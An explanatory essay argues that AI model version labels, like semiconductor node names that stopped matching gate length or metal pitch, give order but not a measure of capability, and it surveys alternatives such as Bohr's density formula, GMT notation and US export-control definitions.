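# AI version labels and the measurement of capability: lessons from semiconductor node names

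## What version labels are and who relies on them

A version label is the public name or number that a maker gives to one generation of a product. "GPT-5" is the version label of an OpenAI model, and "7 nm" is that of a process for manufacturing computer chips. The chip label looks like a length because manufacturers used to name a process after a dimension on the chip, but the number now names a product generation. AI labels never had a unit, but a step from 4 to 5 still looks like a quantity, and officials, forecasters and customers often read it as a sign of how much more the new model can do.

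### How a model comes to be, and when it gets a name

Developers build a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots and coding agents, in stages. The model contains a very large set of numbers, called weights, which start out random and determine what it outputs for a given input. In the first large training run, called pretraining, the model predicts the next piece of text in a huge body of general data, and after each batch an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to improve the predictions. Developers measure the size of such a run in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. A chip that performs a thousand trillion of these every second would need about 317 years to perform 10^25. The largest runs take more operations than that, so developers spread the work over many thousands of chips.

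Post-training follows this first run, and heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026* describes it as refining models for specific tasks. Developers show the model examples of good answers. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a program or a human rater scores the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring behaviour more likely. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) attributes a growing share of recent gains in capability to post-training. Developers can therefore produce several quite different models, months apart, from one set of pretrained weights.

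A snapshot is one fixed set of weights, frozen at a date. Programmers can often request a particular one: "gpt-4o-2024-11-20" is a snapshot, while plain "gpt-4o" is an alias, a pointer that the provider may move to a newer snapshot, as *LLM Code Smells* (2026) explains in a catalogue of common programming mistakes. Users never deal with a bare snapshot, though. They deal with a configuration, meaning the snapshot together with its settings:

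- the reasoning effort, or how long the model may work before it answers;
- the tools it can use, such as web search;
- the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the provider or an application's builder places ahead of the conversation;
- the routing that sends a request to one model or another;
- the safeguards that block some requests and answers.

*Model Routing as a Trust Problem* (2026) adds several more items, including the fallback that sends a request to a different model when the first one is down or refuses. A setting can matter enough to get its own name. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, the two models have the same capabilities, and the main difference for programmers is that only Fable 5 has safety classifiers, which are filters that can decline requests.

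A model usually gets its public name late in development. In March 2026 OpenAI had reportedly finished pretraining a model that it knew only as "Spud", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman reportedly teases a "very strong" model internally*. The company released it as GPT-5.5 on 23 April, one week after a launch by its competitor Anthropic (Axios, *OpenAI releases "Spud" GPT-5.5 model*, 2026). Google's internal names do not match its public ones either. 杨 (2026), in *编程体验接近Opus 5.5？*, a Chinese digest of a Business Insider story, reported that Google tested models called Argon, Barium and Carbon, then chose to sell "Barium-B" as Gemini 4 Argon.

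Companies occasionally announce a version label before they have settled on the model it will refer to. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that Gemini 3.5 Pro would arrive in June 2026. In early September it had still not shipped and Google had discarded internal candidates for it, according to Fortune's *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (2026). During those months the label had a "coming soon" notice but no settled set of weights.

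Developers choose their own version numbers, and no technical rule constrains the choice. The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says GPT-5 is "probably coming sometime this summer"* recounts a 2025 interview in which Altman described a debate inside OpenAI about whether to "turn up the big number" or keep issuing incremental updates. He said naming had been easier when the company trained one big model, released it and then trained the next. The interviewer asked whether he would be able to tell GPT-5 from a very good GPT-4.5. Altman said not necessarily, and that one could keep iterating on 4.5, "or at some point you could call it five." The name also does not have to refer to a single model. In a February 2025 post that Simon Willison reproduced on his blog, Altman wrote that GPT-5 would be a system combining several of the company's technologies.

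Companies choose version names largely for commercial reasons. A new whole number draws attention. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, called it a "generational leap", as quoted in Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Names also sort customers by what they will pay. In the scheme described in OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), the number marks the generation and a second name marks the tier. For each million tokens of output (a token is a word or a piece of one), the company charged $30 for Sol, $15 for Terra and $6 for Luna, so the label "GPT-5.6" alone covered a fivefold range of prices. OpenAI's *Models*, a guide for programmers, recommends Sol for complex reasoning and coding and Luna for cheap work in bulk. This is ordinary product naming, but it causes problems when people outside the company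 treat the name as a measurement.

### Labels and measures

Here, a measure means a stated procedure that another party can repeat. Counting the FLOP used in a training run is a measure, at least for anyone with access to the training records. So is a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers, usually as the percentage of tasks solved. In the footnotes to its GPT-5.6 announcement, for example, OpenAI specified that every model ran through ExploitBench, a test of skill at attacking software, using the benchmark's own test program and five random seeds (five runs that differ only in their random choices). An outsider with the same program can try to get the same score. The phrase "generational leap" is not a measure, because it does not describe a procedure that anyone could repeat.

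Repeating a measurement also requires that the thing measured not change. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) calls this the versioning problem and gives the example of GPT-4o, which had three dated versions when the paper was written and a default that could change at each release. Two careful testers could report different scores for "GPT-4o" and both be right. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) distinguish a family identifier such as "GPT-5", which denotes a product line, from a snapshot identifier, which denotes one unchanging artifact. A benchmark score belongs to a snapshot, or more strictly to a configuration, because the tools and the reasoning effort also affect the result.

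A measure can be repeatable without being useful. The number of letters in a model's name is repeatable, for example, but nobody should regulate by it. Whether a measure tracks what a model can do is a separate and harder question.

Version labels do carry some information. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) put 23 model versions from several vendors in order of release, and within each vendor, the version numbers followed the same order as the release dates. The match is real, but the selection of models contributed to it. For OpenAI, the study left out smaller and larger variants, the "o-series" of reasoning models, and aliases that point to different models over time. It had to use dates to order models across vendors because version numbers could not establish that order.

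So version labels show the order of models within one maker's main line, and that order is mostly chronological. The size of the gap between two version numbers reflects how the developer chose to name the models, not how much they differ. If a developer had sold three successive models as 4, 17 and 18 instead of 4, 4.5 and 5, the models and their order would be the same, but the largest gap would appear to be between the first two.

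### What each reader wants

Thorough safety testing takes time and skilled people, so regulators need a sign that a model differs from those they have already examined and is due for a new review. A new version label is an appealing choice because it is public and easy to check. Current rules offer few alternatives. Abraham and Bucknall found that they often rely on terms such as "material" or "substantial" change without defining when a change counts as one. The public label also comes late for some purposes. OpenAI's staff were using GPT-6 Astra weeks before its launch, so a review that began when the name became public would have missed whatever risks arose inside the company during that time.

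Version labels are least useful to forecasters, who want evenly spaced points on a trend. Suppose three models score 20, 40 and 60 on a benchmark. If their maker sells them as versions 1, 2 and 3, the gain is 20 points per version, and a straight line predicts a score of 80 for version 4, the next whole number. If the maker sells the same models as versions 1, 1.5 and 2, the gain is 40 points per version, and the line predicts 100 for version 3, the next whole number. Plotting the scores against release dates removes this problem.

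Counting a company's releases does not measure how capable its models are. Google shipped four models in its Flash line in 106 days in 2026, but Fortune reported that in early September Google's best model ranked tenth on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks.

Buyers want version labels to rank models, ideally across makers. The number used to be a fair guide within one maker's range, but tiers have made it less reliable. A customer going by the number alone would expect GPT-5.6 Terra to be stronger than GPT-5.5, although OpenAI described it as competitive with GPT-5.5 at half the price. Qué!'s *Google ya tiene cuatro modelos Gemini 4 en siete semanas* (2026) criticized Google in November for releasing four Gemini 4 models in seven weeks, two of them for programming, with no guide to choosing among them. Of these readers, buyers are probably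 at the least risk from a misleading label, because they can try a model on their own work and switch if it disappoints, whereas a regulator who misses a change may not find out until something has gone wrong.

### Three ways a label can mislead

A developer can change a model's version number when the model has barely changed. For example, a developer called Alder might have a model, Alder 3, that solves 61% of the tasks on a coding benchmark. With a rival about to launch, Alder runs a few more days of post-training, reaches 62%, and sells the result as Alder 4. A regulator required to review every new whole-number version would then spend months on a model it had in effect already reviewed, and a forecaster would record a generation of progress when almost nothing had happened. The harm would be mostly wasted effort, with some unwarranted excitement.

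The opposite error, keeping the same label after the model has changed, is more dangerous. A second invented developer, Birch, sells a model called Birch 2, which solves 10% of the tasks on a test of hacking skill when it goes on sale in March. In June the company trains the model heavily with reinforcement learning on security problems and moves the name to the new snapshot, which solves 45%. Customers still see the name "Birch 2", and the safety report from March still has that name in its title, but the report describes a model that nobody uses any more. Birch could cause a similar problem without changing the weights, by removing a filter or adding a tool. Real developers do update models without renaming them. *Chasing Shadows* (2025), a study of pitfalls in security research on language models, points out that minor updates often appear only in a changelog, so one model name can refer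 to different internal versions. Some providers limit the problem. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* says that the weights behind a given model ID never change, but that the routing and safety classifiers around them can.

Two makers can also give the same number to different models. Cedar 5 is the fifth model from a start-up that has always had little money. Dogwood 5 comes from a company that trained it with a hundred times as many FLOP and skipped the numbers 3 and 4 because its marketing department wanted to catch up with a competitor. A procurement rule that admits "version 5 models or later" treats the two as equals, as does a newspaper chart with the version number along the bottom. Neither company has lied, because each number accurately describes the model's place in that company's own catalogue.

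These errors can occur together and partly hide one another. A maker that inflates its numbers one year and updates silently the next may appear to be on trend over the two years. The chip industry encountered all three errors before AI developers did. The number in its node names was once a physical length, and it kept shrinking after it stopped matching one.

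## How chip node names separated from physical dimensions

### Two lengths that used to agree

A transistor is an electrical switch in which a gate turns the current between two contacts, the source and the drain, on or off. In the flat transistors that dominated until the 2010s, the gate length was the distance between source and drain. In *The Node Is Nonsense*, Moore describes gate length as historically the most important dimension for performance, because a shorter gate suggested a faster switch.

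The metal half-pitch measures the wiring, the layers of thin metal lines that run above the transistors and connect them. The pitch of a layer is the distance from the start of one line to the start of the next, so it covers one line and one gap. The half-pitch is half that distance, which equals the width of a line when lines and gaps are equally wide.

A gate is also a thin line, and for decades manufacturers made gates and wires about as narrow as their equipment could print, so the two measurements were nearly equal. In the early 1990s, both were about 0.5 micrometres (µm), or 500 nanometres (nm), in a "0.5 µm" process, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *A Node By Any Other Name*. One number could therefore indicate both how tightly a process packed its circuits and how fast its transistors switched. IEEE's *The International Roadmap for Devices and Systems* (2020), a forecast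 from a professional association of engineers, explains that the industry named processes after this number for that reason.

### The 0.7 rule

Manufacturers aimed to fit twice as many transistors into the same area with each generation. Engineers know this pace as Moore's law, after Gordon Moore, a founder of Intel. (Samuel Moore, who wrote *The Node Is Nonsense*, is a journalist.)

If a transistor takes up a rectangle, multiplying its width and height by a factor s multiplies its area by s². Halving the area requires s² = ½, so s must be about 0.707, which the industry rounded to 0.7. Cutting each side by 30% leaves 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 of the original area, so slightly more than twice as many transistors fit in the same space.

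Each node name came from multiplying the previous one by about 0.7. Starting from 250 nm, this gives 175, which became "180 nm", and the next names were 130, 90, 65, 45, 32 and 22. Manufacturers also offered "half nodes", which shrank each side to 90% of its length, according to WikiChip's *Technology Node*. This reduces the area to 81%, so about 23% more transistors fit in the same space.

The rule links a name to density only if all the chip's features shrink together. A shorter gate saves little area if the wires and neighbouring gates stay as far apart as before.

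### How the gate and the name came apart

In the second half of the 1990s, consumers were buying personal computers, and processor makers competed on speed. They released a new generation every two years instead of every three or four, and each time they cut the gate to 60% of its previous length instead of 70%, according to IEEE. After two generations, a gate was 36% of its original length, compared with 49% under the 0.7 rule. Memory chip makers concentrated on the half-pitch because they wanted to store more bits on a chip.

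According to Intel (2021), node names stopped matching gate length in 1997. That year, Intel's "0.25 µm" process had 0.20 µm gates, and the "0.18 µm" process that followed had 0.13 µm gates. By the "130 nm" node, gates were 70 nm long. At this stage, the names understated how far the gates had shrunk.

With two different lengths to choose from, companies began to pick the calculation that made their process look more advanced. IEEE recounts that a few averaged the half-pitch and the gate length, and that some later used the gate length alone. Intel's "65 nm" process of 2005 had a 32 nm gate and a 105 nm half-pitch. Their average, 68.5 nm, is close to the name, but 65 was also the next number in the series after 90.

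Manufacturers also found ways to improve transistors without shrinking them. Strained silicon went into production in 2003, according to IEEE's *2023 IRDS Chairman's Editorial* (2023), and Intel introduced it at its "90 nm" node. The technique slightly deforms the silicon crystal so that charge moves through it faster at a lower voltage. Around the same time, processors reached the limit of the power they could use without overheating, and clock speeds levelled off. Shortening the gate no longer made processors faster, so much of the reason for naming a process after gate length was gone.

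Gates then stopped shrinking. Intel reached 25 nm at its "45 nm" node, and WikiChip reports that shrinking the gate any further would have given worse results. One problem was leakage, in which some current flows even when the switch is off because the source and drain are too close together. To control this, Intel adopted the FinFET in 2011, at the "22 nm" node. In a FinFET, the silicon channel stands up like a fin and the gate wraps around three sides of it. The new transistors had 26 nm gates, a 40 nm half-pitch and fins 8 nm wide, so none of these dimensions matched the node name. Paolo Gargini, an Intel veteran who chairs the IEEE roadmap, told Moore that the node number by then had "absolutely no meaning".

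| Node name | Gate length | Gate length divided by name | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 µm (500 nm) | 500 nm | 1.00 | WikiChip |
| 0.25 µm (250 nm) | 200 nm | 0.80 | WikiChip |
| 0.18 µm (180 nm) | 130 nm | 0.72 | WikiChip |
| 130 nm | 70 nm | 0.54 | Moore |
| 65 nm | 32 nm | 0.49 | Semiconductor Engineering |
| 45 nm | 25 nm | 0.56 | WikiChip |
| 22 nm | 26 nm | 1.18 | Moore |

The label shrank by a factor of 5.9 from "130 nm" to "22 nm" (130 ÷ 22), while the gate shrank by a factor of 2.7 (70 ÷ 26). Nearly all of the gate's shrinkage came early, and the gate grew by a nanometre between "45 nm" and "22 nm" even as the label halved.

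The wiring dimensions followed the labels more closely. Intel's half-pitch fell from 105 nm at "65 nm" to 40 nm at "22 nm", a factor of 2.6, while the label fell by a factor of 3. So the names still had some connection with the chip, as a rough count of generations. Multiplying 130 by 0.7 five times gives about 22, and each of those steps should double the density.

### Why the names went on shrinking

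In the last stage of IEEE's account, each node was defined as 70% of the previous node's name. A company following this rule can name its next process before anyone has measured it. The industry's roadmap group tried to give up the word "node" in 2005, but manufacturers kept using it, and in 2009 the group announced that it would stop eliminating references to it. Intel acknowledges on a support page that the industry stopped basing names on physical dimensions many years ago but kept using "decreasing numbers that evoke units of dimension".

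Any one company that stopped would have been at a disadvantage to its competitors. Intel's main rivals, TSMC and Samsung, are foundries, which manufacture chips that other companies design (Samsung also designs its own). *Intel's Process Roadmap to 2025* (Cutress, 2021) explains that the foundries gave new numbers to modest improvements. Samsung's "6 nm", "5 nm" and "4 nm" processes were all refinements of its "7 nm" process. Intel saved new numbers for big changes and marked refinements with plus signs, until "14++++" became an industry joke.

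As a result, the same number could refer to very different chips. More Than Moore's *IBM Announces 0.7nm Process Node, Introduces NanoStack* (2026) lists transistor densities calculated with one formula. Intel's "10 nm" process has 100 million transistors per square millimetre, while TSMC's has 56 million. Intel's process was closer in density to the "7 nm" processes of TSMC (108 million) and Samsung (102 million). Intel was still behind, because its "10 nm" process was years late and TSMC had moved on to "5 nm" by 2021, but the names made the gap look a generation wider than it was.

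In July 2021 Intel renamed only the processes it had not yet brought to market. "10 nm Enhanced SuperFin" became "Intel 7", "7 nm" became "Intel 4", and "5 nm" became "Intel 20A". Intel was opening its factories to outside customers at the time, and said those customers needed a clearer way to compare its processes with those of other manufacturers.

Under the 0.7 rule, a step from 10 to 7 should double the density, but Intel justified the name "Intel 7" by energy efficiency instead. WikiChip Fuse's *Intel 2021 Process Technology Update* (2021) quotes Ann Kelleher, who ran Intel's technology development, as saying that a 10 to 15% gain in performance per watt was equivalent to a full node. WikiChip Fuse did not fully agree that Intel needed to rename its nodes. Cutress, who had privately lobbied for the change, applauded it. An Intel executive had once told him that the customers who cared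 already knew the difference, but Cutress was more concerned about enthusiasts and financial analysts, who often did not. The new names did make comparisons between companies fairer, but they also made a refinement look like a new generation within Intel's own series.

Foundries went further that same year. In *Nanometer Nonsense*, an editorial for TechInsights, a firm that takes chips apart and measures them, Gwennap accused TSMC and Samsung of letting customers advertise "5 nm" chips as "4 nm". Samsung had announced "4 nm" production for late 2021, and TSMC moved its own "4 nm" date forward by two quarters to match. TechInsights examined MediaTek's Dimensity 9000, the first chip from TSMC's "4 nm" process, and found that its critical dimensions were exactly those of TSMC's "5 nm" chips.

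Some versions of Samsung's Galaxy S22 phone contained a "4 nm" Samsung processor, and others contained a "5 nm" one that Samsung made for Qualcomm. According to Gwennap, the companies did not want buyers to prefer one version, so they launched the Qualcomm chip as "4 nm" under a new process name, 4LPX. TechInsights found 4LPX physically no different from the existing "5 nm" process, 5LPE. Samsung's own processor, which really was "4 nm", turned out worse, with many defects and poor power efficiency.

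Gwennap acknowledged that 4LPX might offer some benefit other than density, but thought the honest name would then have been 5LPX. Even a genuine "4 nm" process was only a small advance over "5 nm", with each side of a circuit 5% shorter and its area 10% smaller. If the names were actual lengths, the area would have fallen by 36%.

### What the newest nodes measure

The newest names use ångströms, or tenths of a nanometre. Intel's 18A stands for 18 ångströms, or 1.8 nm. TSMC calls its current generation N2, and its plans through 2029 include A16, A14, A13 and A12, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC unveils process technology roadmap through 2029* (2026).

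The basic spacings in Intel's 18A process are much larger than the 1.8 nm its name suggests. Tom's Hardware's *Intel details 18A process technology* (2025) reports that the distance from one gate to the next is 50 nm, the same as in the two previous processes, Intel 4 and Intel 3. The pitch of the tightest wires rose from 30 nm to 32 nm.

Intel's 18A process is about 30% denser than Intel 3, although the gate spacing is 50 nm in both. Designers assemble chips from standard cells, which are ready-made blocks of transistors with a fixed height. In the high-density version, Intel reduced that height from 210 nm to 160 nm, partly by moving the power wires to the back of the chip. Height multiplied by gate spacing gives a rough measure of cell area, which fell from 10,500 square nanometres (210 × 50) to 8,000 (160 × 50), so about 1.31 times as many cells fit in the same space. If the names were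 physical dimensions, shrinking from 3 nm to 1.8 nm would have raised the density 2.8 times.

Reviving the old definition would not solve the problem. The IEEE editorial complained that companies had "largely abused" the 1994 half-pitch definition, and calculated that under it the most advanced chips of 2023 were at 12 nm. By that definition Intel 3 is a 15 nm process and 18A is a 16 nm one, so Intel's node number would have risen even though its chips became denser. Similarly, *SMIC's third-gen 7nm node shows smaller metal pitch than Intel 18A* (Shilov, 2026) reports that the Chinese manufacturer SMIC has a "7 nm" process with more closely spaced wires than 18A but much lower transistor density.

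Intel added only a letter to the name of 18A for its next version, 18A-P, which keeps the same gate spacing and cell heights and delivers 9% more performance at the same power. Intel (2026) announced in June that 18A-P had entered an early stage of production. TSMC gives smaller changes a new number. In nanometres, the name of its A14 process, due in 2028, is 0.7 times that of N2. That ratio once meant a doubling of density, but TSMC promises an increase of just over 20%. For A13, a direct shrink of A14, TSMC (2026) gives an area saving of 6%.

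In June 2026, IBM announced a "sub-1 nanometer" research process that is still about five years from market. IBM's *Introducing the first sub-1 nanometer node chip* describes "transistor nodes that are just 0.7 nanometers" wide and adds that a red blood cell is about 10,000 times larger. Much further down, the page explains that the figure does not correspond to the width of the chip's metal wires. The gates are 42 to 45 nm apart, according to More Than Moore, so a row of about 160 would span the blood cell. In IBM's earlier "2 nm" process, they were 45 to 48 nm apart. The Next Web's *IBM says it has built the first sub-1nm chip technology* (2026) warned readers that a node name no longer measures anything physical, but someone who read only IBM's opening paragraphs would have thought it did.

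IBM roughly doubled transistor density by stacking transistors on top of one another. If its transistors had shrunk in proportion to the node names, the density would have risen about eightfold.

### A false end to progress

The names also made the future of chips look worse than it was, and Moore compares the falling numbers to a doomsday clock. A nanometre is barely the width of five silicon atoms, so anyone who took "5 nm", "3 nm" and "2 nm" for lengths would conclude that shrinking was nearly over.

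The real dimensions left much more room to shrink. Chips that went on sale as "5 nm" in 2020 had a tightest metal pitch of 36 nm, or a half-pitch of 18 nm. IEEE expected printing to reach its limit at a half-pitch of 7 to 8 nm around the end of the decade. Shrinking the half-pitch from 18 nm to 7.5 nm in both directions would multiply the density by almost six, which is between two and three doublings. Beyond that, manufacturers could stack transistors in layers, as IBM has since done in the laboratory.

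Researchers worried that the false end point was driving people away from the field. In June 2019 a group that included H.-S. Philip Wong of Stanford and Tsu-Jae King Liu of Berkeley met to discuss replacing the node name. Liu told Moore they all felt their field was becoming less attractive to top students, who saw little future in a technology that seemed to have ten years left. This was the group's impression, not a measured effect, but it is plausible because students choosing a speciality have to guess how long it will last. The group wanted a measure that would rise with progress and have no natural end.

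Misreading node names as physical dimensions led people to overestimate how much transistors had shrunk and underestimate how much further chips could improve.

### What the names still got right

Within one company, a smaller number has usually meant a denser process. More Than Moore's list bears this out for all three leading manufacturers:

| Maker | Millions of transistors per square millimetre, in order of name |
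|---|---|
| TSMC | "10 nm" 56; N7 108; N5 138; N3P 224; N2 236 |
| Samsung | 8LPP 61; 7LPP 102; 4LPP 138; 3GAP 183; SF2 206 |
| Intel | "14 nm" 44; "10 nm" 100; Intel 3 140; 18A 184 |

For a customer who had already chosen a manufacturer, the name was therefore an adequate guide to which process was newer and denser. Gwennap conceded that a lower number had at least indicated some progress in density until the false "4 nm" chips appeared. Those chips, which the list does not include, are the main exception.

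Outsiders also had few published measurements to use instead. Angstronomics' *The Truth of TSMC 5nm* notes that TSMC's technical paper on that process contained no transistor dimensions. Journalists and analysts estimated its density by multiplying the known density of "7 nm" by the improvement TSMC advertised, which gave figures such as 171 million transistors per square millimetre. Cutress printed that number in 2021, and it is about a quarter higher than the 138 million in the later list.

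The order of the node names was more informative than the size of the gaps between their numbers. From N5 to N3P, the number in TSMC's node name fell by 40% and density rose by 63%. From N3P to N2, the number fell by a third but density rose by only 5%, although N2 introduced a new type of transistor.

Node names from different companies don't even rank processes by density. Intel's 18A fits about 18% fewer transistors than TSMC's N3P into the same area, although its name implies higher density. 18A might still be the better choice for chips where speed matters more than density. TechInsights expected it to outperform even TSMC's denser N2, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel's 18A and TSMC's N2 process nodes compared*.

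## What replaced the node name in industry and in export law

Node names cannot reliably rank the processes of different companies, so several engineers proposed publishing transistor density instead. They had to decide which density to publish, because density varies across a chip. The densest part is usually the SRAM, the fast memory next to a processor's logic circuits. SRAM consists of large, regular arrays of six-transistor cells, whereas logic circuits are irregular and need more wiring. Moore reports that an SRAM array made on TSMC's "5 nm" process held the equivalent of 286 million transistors per square millimetre, about twice the 138 million that analysts calculate for logic on the same process.

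US officials faced a similar problem in 2022, when they began restricting exports of advanced chips and chip-making equipment to China. They needed definitions that a company could not get around by renaming a product.

### Bohr's weighted density

In 2017 Mark Bohr, who directed process architecture and integration at Intel, proposed calculating density from two standard cells that appear in almost every chip design. The small one is a two-input NAND gate, a basic logic circuit with four transistors. The large one is a scan flip-flop, which stores one bit and contains extra circuitry for testing the finished chip. New Electronics' *Intel fellow calls for standardised density metric* gives the formula:

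density = 0.6 × (NAND transistors ÷ NAND area) + 0.4 × (flip-flop transistors ÷ flip-flop area)

The weights of 0.6 and 0.4 reflect the mix of very small and very large cells in a typical design. In *Let's clear up the node naming mess*, Bohr asked every chip maker to disclose this figure whenever it referred to a node, and to report the size of an SRAM cell alongside it because the proportion of SRAM varies so much between chips. He also pointed out that reverse-engineering firms could easily check the numbers.

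Intel's 18A process shows how the calculation works. Its gates are 50 nm apart, and its high-density cells are 160 nm tall. Angstronomics assumes that a NAND cell is three gate spacings wide and that a flip-flop is 19 wide and contains 32 transistors. With those assumptions:

- The NAND cell covers 3 × 50 × 160 = 24,000 square nanometres. Four transistors in that area come to 166.7 million per square millimetre.
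- The flip-flop covers 19 × 50 × 160 = 152,000 square nanometres. Its 32 transistors come to 210.5 million per square millimetre.
- The weighted result is 0.6 × 166.7 + 0.4 × 210.5, or about 184 million.

This matches the figure for 18A in More Than Moore's list of densities. The same calculation for Intel 3, which has 210 nm cells, gives 140 million, which also matches the list.

The formula still leaves some choices to the user. Angstronomics acknowledges that the width of a large cell and the number of transistors in it can differ between nodes. If the flip-flop had 36 transistors in the same area, the result for 18A would be 195 million, 6% higher. Some processes also need a wider gap between neighbouring cells, and for those Angstronomics adds one gate spacing to the width of each cell. Adding that spacing to 18A's cells, with its other dimensions unchanged, would lower the result to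 155 million.

Published density figures for Intel's "14 nm" process differ by about 17%, which is as large as some of the advances that manufacturers now sell under a new name. Intel's *14 nm technology fact sheet* gives 37.5 million transistors per square millimetre, while More Than Moore's list gives 44 million. The gap could come from different assumptions about the cells or from different versions of the process.

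Bohr's formula has nevertheless become widely used among analysts. WikiChip describes it as a revival of similar measures that people had used rarely and then abandoned. SemiWiki's *Leading Edge Logic Comparison* (2018) put four manufacturers on a common scale, using wire and gate spacings, cell heights and the gaps between cells. It gave Intel a slight lead in 2017 and forecast that TSMC would overtake Intel in 2018. Kevin Gillespie, a senior engineer at the processor designer AMD, told Moore that the company uses something similar to Bohr's formula internally.

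The formula did not change what manufacturers call their products. Even Intel, which employed the formula's author, did not use density to justify the name "Intel 7" four years later.

### Gate pitch, metal pitch and tiers

Paolo Gargini of the IEEE roadmap proposed a different replacement in 2020, a notation called GMT. G is the contacted gate pitch, the minimum distance from one transistor's gate to the next. M is the metal pitch, the minimum distance from one wire to the next. T is the number of tiers, or layers of transistors stacked on the chip. The "5 nm" generation becomes G48M36T1, with both pitches in nanometers.

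Multiplying G by M gives a good estimate of a transistor's smallest possible area, according to Brian Cline, a research engineer at the chip designer Arm. For G48M36T1 the area is 1,728 square nanometres, which would allow 579 million transistors per square millimetre. Real logic is far less dense because every later step in the design adds area.

The 2020 IEEE roadmap printed GMT values alongside the industry's node names. The last two columns below compare the density growth each notation implies. Growth under GMT is calculated from G × M divided by the number of tiers, and growth under the node names by treating the names as lengths.

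| Year | Industry name | GMT | Density since 2020, from GMT | Density since 2020, from the name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | "5" | G48M36 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2022 | "3" | G45M24 | 1.6 | 2.8 |
| 2025 | "2.1" | G42M20 | 2.1 | 5.7 |
| 2028 | "1.5" | G40M16 | 2.7 | 11 |
| 2031 | "1.0 eq" | G38M16T2 | 5.7 | 25 |
| 2034 | "0.7 eq" | G38M16T4 | 11 | 51 |

The table also shows that nearly all of the projected gain between 2028 and 2031 comes from adding a second tier, since the gate pitch shrinks by only 2 nm and the metal pitch stays the same. The node names don't reflect this change. They continue downward as before, with "eq" for "equivalent".

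One advantage of GMT is that its forecasts can be proved wrong. The roadmap expected gates 42 nm apart and wires 20 nm apart in 2025. Intel's 18A, described in detail that year, has gates 50 nm apart and wires 32 nm apart. Nobody could have detected the shortfall from the names, because "18A" sounds more advanced than the forecast "2.1".

The three GMT parameters don't fully determine transistor density, although Gargini told Moore that they were "all you need to know to assess transistor density". In GMT notation, Intel 3 is G50M30T1 and the newer 18A is G50M32T1, which makes 18A look about 6% less dense. It is actually about 31% denser because its cells are shorter. Bohr's formula captures this improvement because it uses the area of whole cells. The advantage of GMT is that anyone with a good microscope can measure the two distances and count the tiers, without having to choose a flip-flop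 as Bohr's formula requires.

### Three densities for a whole system

The academics who met at Berkeley in 2019 wanted their measure, called LMC, to describe more than the processor. A computer consists of logic, memory and the connections between them, so the group proposed a density for each, all per square millimetre:

- D<sub>L</sub>, the number of logic transistors;
- D<sub>M</sub>, the number of cells in main memory, which today is usually DRAM, a type of memory that stores each bit as electric charge;
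- D<sub>C</sub>, the number of connections between logic and main memory.

On a chip with several layers, LMC counts everything above a given square millimetre, so it has no built-in upper limit. The group argued that the three densities had grown in balance for decades, in systems ranging from phones to supercomputers, and that future computers would need similar growth in all three.

The group did not fix a way to measure logic density, leaving that for the industry to debate. This matters because the published values differ. According to IEEE Spectrum, the group's paper described a system using the best technology of the time as [38M, 383M, 12K], with M for million and K for thousand. Moore's later feature in the same magazine described a system combining the best of all three as [260M, 200M, 12K]. The connection density is the same in both, but the feature's logic density is almost seven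 times higher and its memory density about half as high.

A reader who compared the two would wrongly conclude that logic had improved enormously within months while memory had got worse. SRAM probably explains part of the logic figures, since the highest D<sub>L</sub> value Moore mentions comes from the 286-million SRAM array. Even that number differs from the 260 million in the feature's own summary.

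Using three numbers also makes some comparisons impossible. If one system has denser logic and another has denser memory, LMC does not determine which is more advanced. The group would probably have considered this accurate, but a buyer or an official who needs a ranking would have to decide how much weight to give each number.

### What engineers objected to

Michael Mayberry, then Intel's chief technology officer, thought one number had long been unable to describe a node, since customers care about performance and other qualities as well as density. He still thought an agreed measure, even an imperfect one, would be more useful than node names. He wanted LMC to specify more precisely what to measure and how, including which memory counts as "main" when a computer has several layers of it. The definition of main memory matters in practice because the AI chip maker Cerebras builds a giant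 chip whose main memory is SRAM next to its processing cores, with no separate memory chip to connect.

Cline doubted that any single logic density could suit every kind of chip. Graphics processors, phone processors and AI processors contain different proportions of logic and SRAM. Arm had tried to find a single measure and given up, and now measures the density of functional blocks in complete processor designs. Several experts similarly suggested that every manufacturer report the average density of the same large block, such as a widely available Arm processor. This would be closer to what customers build, but a manufacturer would have to lay out the whole block before it could report a number.

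Gurtej Singh Sandhu, a vice president at Micron, said that cost per bit was still the most important measure for memory and storage. Gregg Bartlett of GlobalFoundries questioned whether most of the industry needed a new measure at all. His company had stopped developing a "7 nm" process in 2018, and only Intel, Samsung and TSMC were still pursuing the smallest nodes.

These are good objections to using density as a measure of overall quality, but weaker objections to reporting it accurately. A manufacturer can publish density, speed and cost, none of which the node name provides, and customers can decide which matters most.

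### How export law defines an advanced logic chip

The Bureau of Industry and Security, an agency of the US Department of Commerce, had to define "advanced-node integrated circuits" for both logic and memory chips without waiting for the industry to agree. Its rules restrict what companies may send to factories that make these circuits in China and certain other countries.

The definition in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) covers a logic chip if its process is at the "16/14 nanometer" node or below, or if it uses non-planar transistors, such as FinFETs, instead of the older, flat kind.

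The bureau tied the term "16/14 nanometer" to a chart of industry node ranges in the 2016 edition of the IEEE roadmap, which a manufacturer cannot change by renaming its process. The test of transistor shape is a second safeguard, because an inspector can see the shape under an electron microscope whatever the process is called. The definition would still cover a FinFET process sold as "20 nm".

The "or" makes the definition broader than the 16 nm figure suggests. Intel's "22 nm" process of 2011 meets the definition because it used FinFETs. The bureau accepted some overreach of this kind to get a test that does not depend on names.

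A chip of NAND, the flash memory that stores files in phones and computers, meets the definition if it has 128 or more layers.

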